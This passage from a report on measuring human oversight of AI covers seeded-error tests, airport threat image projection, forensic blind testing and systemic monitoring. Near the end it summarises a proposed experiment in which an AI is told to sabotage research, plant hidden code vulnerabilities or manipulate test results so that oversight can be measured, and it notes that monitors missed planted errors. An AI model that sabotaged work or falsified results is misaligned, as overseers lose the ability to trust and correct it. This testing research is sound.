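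An expected loss also depends on costs that people may dispute. An auditor could rate the same review as worthwhile or wasteful depending on whether they counted the tenant's time or the employee's. Auditors would therefore do well to first publish the detection and false alarm rates for each kind of error, so that others can apply their own costs.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
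| Detection rate and false alarm rate | How many errors the overseer stops, and how many right outputs they reject | Why errors get through |
| d-prime | Ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones | Whether that ability is enough for the stakes |
| Criterion, *c* | Readiness to object | Whether it suits the AI's real error rate |
| Relative AI reliance | Whether the overseer has learned to dismiss good advice | Errors the overseer and the AI share |
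| Relative self-reliance | Whether the overseer has learned to defer to bad advice | The same, and how the overseer acts when not asked to answer first |
| Calibration error by confidence band | How the overseer has learned to read the score | Ability to tell right from wrong within a band |
| Detection rate by exposure | Whether checking improves or declines with experience | The cause, unless false alarms are tracked too |
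| Outputs needed to adjust | How fast old habits give way after the AI changes | Differences in how many errors each overseer has met |
| Comparison with the AI alone and with people alone | Whether the review adds anything | Which habit is at fault, and how serious each mistake is |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Whether to change how often the overseer follows the AI, or when | Cases where both are wrong, and disputes about costs |

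## How can oversight be tested before a real failure does it?

Most of the measures in the previous section need outputs already known to be wrong. An organization could wait for its AI to produce them, but the wait gets longer as the AI improves. Suppose the property company wants to see how Ana handles 60 wrong dates, and its AI now gets one date wrong in every 1,000 replies. Ana would have to review about 60,000 replies, and someone else would have to work out the right date for each. At five minutes a lease, that would take 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work.

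The company could instead put wrong dates in 60 of 3,000 replies, so that 2% of the replies Ana sees contain a planted error, and stop those replies from reaching tenants. The hard part is making sure Ana treats the planted errors as she would real ones. Airports have the longest experience with this problem, because they have planted fake weapons in X-ray images of luggage for more than two decades.

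### How many seeded errors are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an overseer's detection rate. If Ana catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her detection rate in the test is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The table shows how this range narrows with more seeded errors if she keeps catching 80% of them.

| Wrong dates | Caught | Plausible true detection rate (95% interval) | Replies needed if 2% contain a seeded error | Replies needed if 1 in 1,000 contains a natural error |
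|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 60 | 48 | 68–88% | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 20,000 | 400,000 |

Halving the range takes about four times as many errors.

A perfect score needs a large sample too. If Ana misses none of 60, her true miss rate is probably below 5%, because someone who missed 5% of errors would get through 60 without a miss only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time. After a perfect 20, the same reasoning rules out only miss rates above about 14%. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of errors.)

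Large blind spots show up much sooner. If the 20 errors include five that ignore a lease addendum and Ana misses all five, bad luck is a poor explanation. Someone who catches 80% of such errors would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 tests. Changes over time are harder to establish, since a fall from 16 of 20 errors caught in one month to 10 of 20 in another could be chance.

### A test in steps

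To find out how Ana has adapted, the company has to follow her over time. If she reviews about 1,000 replies a month, the test could run like this:

| Stage | Replies | Seeded errors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she uses the AI | 100 | None | Unassisted baseline |
| Month 1 | 1,000 | 20 | Detection before habits form |
| Months 2–5 | 4,000 | None | Ordinary work, so that habits can form |
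| Month 6 | 1,000 | 20 | Detection after habits form |
| Month 7 | 1,000 | 20 of a new kind | Response to an unannounced change |
| After each model update | 1,000 | 20 | Whether old habits still fit |

The company first has to list the kinds of error that matter, including things the AI might leave out. Omissions are easy to leave off the list and hard to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People have similar trouble with bleeds that a scanning tool fails to flag.

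The baseline should include the same kinds of leases that will later carry seeded errors. If Ana gets 90% of the addendum leases right when she works alone but catches only half of the seeded errors on them, she has probably come to trust the AI too much on these leases. If she gets only half right alone, she needs training in reading addenda. A test without a baseline can't distinguish these cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) seeded several categories of error into AI-written plans for office writing tasks, and deliberately left out unaided work so that everyone judged the same plans. That design works for comparing interfaces, but it can't show whether participants would have avoided the same errors on their own.

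The seeded errors in month 1 may change Ana's habits by teaching her that the AI makes mistakes. If the company has several overseers, it could give half of them seeded errors from the start and the other half none until month 6, then compare the two groups. It should also wait until the end of each stage to tell people what they caught and missed, because immediate feedback, though good training, would alter the habits the test is meant to measure.

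In month 7, the company moves the wrong dates to a kind of lease that the AI used to get right, such as month-to-month tenancies, and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged. It can then count how many errors Ana misses before she adjusts. Schlicker and colleagues ran a shorter version of this stage with heart sounds. The AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 recordings, which is too few for long-standing habits to form.

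The last stage repeats for as long as the company uses the AI. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a guide for EU institutions, asks them to re-evaluate their oversight procedures after every update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. It also recommends periodically testing people without the system. If a vendor updates its model every month, separate tests will soon overlap, and it is more practical to seed a small number of errors continuously.

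### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that they almost never see. In *threat image projection*, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. The software records whether the screener found each fake item, and the EU requires extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

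Most of these screeners are looking for weapons, not checking an AI. But Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically, so its operators' job is closer to an overseer's.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many fake items it takes to score one person fairly. They judged this by *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. A common rule of thumb is that reliability should be 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual.

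Reliability rises with the number of items according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the reliability of a test and *r*ₖ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. On average, 125 fake items gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 214 items (*k* = 1.71) and 0.9 would take 481 (*k* = 3.85). These numbers depend on how much the screeners differ, so they would not apply exactly to another job, but they suggest that 20 seeded errors are far too few to rank Ana against a colleague of similar ability.

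Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the fake items with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores also caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of catching the item, which would raise a typical screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already advised pooling a lot of data on each screener and using a large, representative library of threats.

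The method has several known faults:

- Scores on the fake items are too high. Screeners found a larger share of them than the 79% they found in covert tests.
- The test wears out. The average score climbed over the four years, and the number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because screeners near the top of the scale no longer differed much. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The data could not separate the two.
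- The software recorded misses but not false alarms for each screener. Many rejected bags contained something harmless but against the rules, such as a large bottle of liquid, so nobody could calculate d-prime or the criterion.
- A new scanner can make the method obsolete. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection*, describe how hard it is to insert a convincing threat into the three-dimensional images that newer machines produce.

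### Do seeded errors measure the real thing?

Some of the fake weapons projected into X-ray images to test baggage screeners look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 images from a real airport, with and without the projected item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, such as a tilted bomb beside a laptop and belt lying flat in a tray. Screeners scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on these images, which raised the airport's overall score by only about one point.

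A less obvious but more important flaw was that the software often placed weapons in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, whereas a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Excluding the images of uncluttered bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest having the software choose fuller bags more often, which would also make odd-looking images rarer.

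The property company faces both problems. A date that is off by a year would be too easy to catch, and an error the AI never makes would be unrealistic. The best source of realistic errors is the AI's own past mistakes, adapted to new leases. Before using them, the company could ask employees who are not taking the test to tell planted errors from natural ones, and rewrite any planted errors that stand out. It should also check that every planted error is in the intended document and that the error-free cases contain no planted errors, as *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) did with independent checks.

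Even realistic seeded errors cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. Litvak did not know how the planted errors compared with those in real papers. The problem is worse for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to act flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. A high detection rate on seeded errors is therefore evidence that overseers catch known kinds of error, but only weak evidence that they will catch new ones.

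Seeding also makes errors look more common than they are. If 1,000 replies contain one natural error and the company seeds 20 more, Ana will see 21 wrong dates instead of one, and the prevalence effect should make her catch a larger share. The company could spread the 20 errors over 10,000 replies, but then the test would take ten months. It could also seed a single error per person, as Anthropic did, but then it could score only the group, not each person.

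Another answer is to keep seeding permanently. Airports deliberately raise the number of apparent threats to keep screeners alert. If the company does the same, Ana's extra alertness becomes part of her normal work, which the test measures correctly. The objection is much stronger against a one-month audit whose result the company applies to the other eleven months.

With permanent seeding, screeners may see threats only as projected images. According to Buser and colleagues, these screeners may then assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that the suspicious item wasn't one of its fakes. The researchers recommend adding frequent covert tests to remind screeners that a real threat can turn up. An overseer who learned to look only for the company's seeded errors would need similar reminders from real cases.

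### When people know about the test

People may work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. Crime laboratories have long had this problem, because analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) reported that it had begun adding test cases to the ordinary workload in five of its sections, so that analysts no longer knew whether a case was real. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that this method depends on the laboratory's case managers, who stand between the people requesting a test and the analysts doing it.

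The laboratory submitted 317 such cases in blood alcohol analysis between September 2015 and July 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. No alcohol was present in 89 of them, and the other 228 contained it at one of five known concentrations. Across the whole laboratory, analysts recognized only 51 of the 901 test cases completed from 2015 to 2018, or about 6%. Forensic analysts examine the evidence themselves rather than review an AI's conclusion, but the property company could copy the arrangement by having whoever assigns replies to Ana mix in the seeded ones.

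The company can tell overseers that it plants tests, as long as it doesn't reveal which replies are tests. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the airport was monitoring them with fake items, but not which bags would contain one. An overseer who knows that any reply might be a test has a reason to check all of them. If the company plans to keep planting tests, it loses little by announcing them, and it avoids deceiving its staff about their job.

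### Preventing harm

An error planted to test reviewers can hurt someone if nobody catches it. A tenant given a wrong date may lose money, and a clinician shown a false flag may order a needless test. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "red team" injections of anomalies, but only when they neither affect people nor worsen the operator's performance. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

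In the property company, the safest design would automatically block every seeded reply, whatever Ana decides, and then send the tenant the correct version. The company would need to keep a list of all seeded errors outside the review software, so that a crash could not release one. It should also keep seeded cases out of its business statistics and out of any data it uses to retrain the AI, which might otherwise learn from Ana's approval of a wrong date.

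Some work cannot be delayed even briefly. A radiologist who spends ten minutes on a fake bleed in an emergency department keeps a real patient waiting. Hospitals might have to run such tests on old scans in separate sessions, but radiologists would then know they were being tested and, as the mammogram study showed, may find more cancers than they do in the clinic.

### From testing to punishment

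Once an organization scores each overseer, managers may want to use the scores to reward and punish people, as some airports already do. Suppose the property company requires a score of at least 14 out of 20, or 70%. An employee whose true detection rate is 80% would fail about 9% of the time, while one whose true rate is 60% would pass 25% of the time.

Even airports, with hundreds of fake items per screener, often lack enough data to measure individual screeners reliably. In the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 fake items, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. A reliability of 0.9 required 728, and no screener had seen that many.

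Punishment could also damage the test, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to share descriptions of seeded cases or to reject anything slightly odd. The company has to score false alarms as well, to discourage needless rejections.

The EDPS recommends using failures to find causes, "not scapegoating". If eight of ten overseers miss the same seeded error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the training or the workload than the individual overseers. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing different designs of oversight, and treat effectiveness as something an organization reaches through repeated testing and revision. The property company could, for example, show half its overseers a clause number with each date, seed the same errors for both halves, and keep the version that helps overseers catch more of them. Comparing groups needs less data per person than ranking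 individuals, and it avoids making anyone's job depend on how they handled 20 dates.

An overseer may also score well on a test because it leaves out pressures of the real job. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who believes that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, the doctor must document the reasons for not doing a biopsy, and may face legal liability if the AI turns out to be right. A test on old cases removes that risk, so doctors may reject false flags there that they would accept in the clinic.

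### Who has published such tests?

Anthropic's trial of planted commands is the largest published example from 2026 involving a company's own product. It covers only a small part of the test described above, because it planted one kind of danger once per person, had no unassisted baseline, did not follow people over months and did not change the agent.

Researchers outside the companies have run similar experiments. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes one in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had made the error. The second readers of mammograms described earlier did the opposite. The direction of the effect apparently depends on the setting, which is a good reason for an organization to test its own overseers instead of relying on a figure measured on someone else's.

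AI companies could also test how well they oversee AI that works on their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden vulnerabilities into code or manipulate test results, then reports what percentage of these actions its oversight catches, overall and for each type of task. The paper rates the experiment's feasibility as low to moderate, since the company would need an isolated copy of its research environment. The experiment would measure only the company's capacity for oversight, which the paper distinguishes from the oversight it achieves in practice. For example, staff could catch every act of sabotage in the copy but be too busy to check for sabotage in the real system.

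Regulators so far mostly ask organizations to run tests, without requiring them to publish the results. The ICO expects a documented plan with a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances, and wants the results to reach senior management. The EDPS checklist lists the error detection rate among the indicators an institution could track, but it is intended for self-assessment, not formal compliance.

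### What only the organization can see

Some failures cannot be detected from any single decision. Suppose an AI recommends interviews for 40% of male applicants and 30% of equally qualified women. Each recommendation can look reasonable to the recruiter who reviews it, and seeded errors would not test for the problem because no individual output is clearly wrong. The company would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have a good chance of distinguishing the gap from random variation.

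Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish *real-time* oversight of individual outputs from *systemic* oversight, which uses data from days or weeks of work and can lead to retraining the AI or redesigning the job. The sepsis warnings described earlier needed systemic oversight.

The simplest systemic check is to recheck a random sample of finished decisions. The EDPS gives 10% as an example and asks for a mix of outcomes, so a company would recheck rejected job applicants as well as those it hired. In one month of 1,000 replies, a 10% sample would probably include one of the nine wrong dates that Ben approved. Over ten months, it would include about nine of Ben's and one of Ana's, which is enough to tell the two overseers apart. Rechecking the ten months of samples would take about 83 hours per overseer. The rechecker should not see the AI's answer first, or they may repeat the overseer's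 mistake.

Seeded errors make these records more useful because the company can estimate how many real errors got through. If its overseers catch 80% of the seeded errors and also find 40 real ones in a year, the AI probably made about 50 real errors, and about 10 reached tenants. If real errors are harder to spot and overseers catch only 60% of them, the AI made about 67, and about 27 reached tenants. Complaints can help show which estimate is closer. If 20 tenants complain about wrong dates, the first estimate is too low and the seeded errors were too easy to spot.

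Agreement between overseers is easier to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. If Ana and Ben review the same 200 replies and disagree on 15, at least one of them is wrong each time, and a third person needs to check only those 15 leases. But comparing their reviews won't expose an error that both of them make, such as reading "two calendar months" as 60 days.

Monitoring at this level can fail too, and an organization can test it in the same way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* describes an artificial test with 120 sets of documents, 100 of which contained one planted error each. The monitoring data for those 100 were statistically indistinguishable from those for the 20 error-free sets. The researchers could discover this only because they had planted the errors. A hospital that saw the same data from a system in use would have had no reason to suspect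 a problem.
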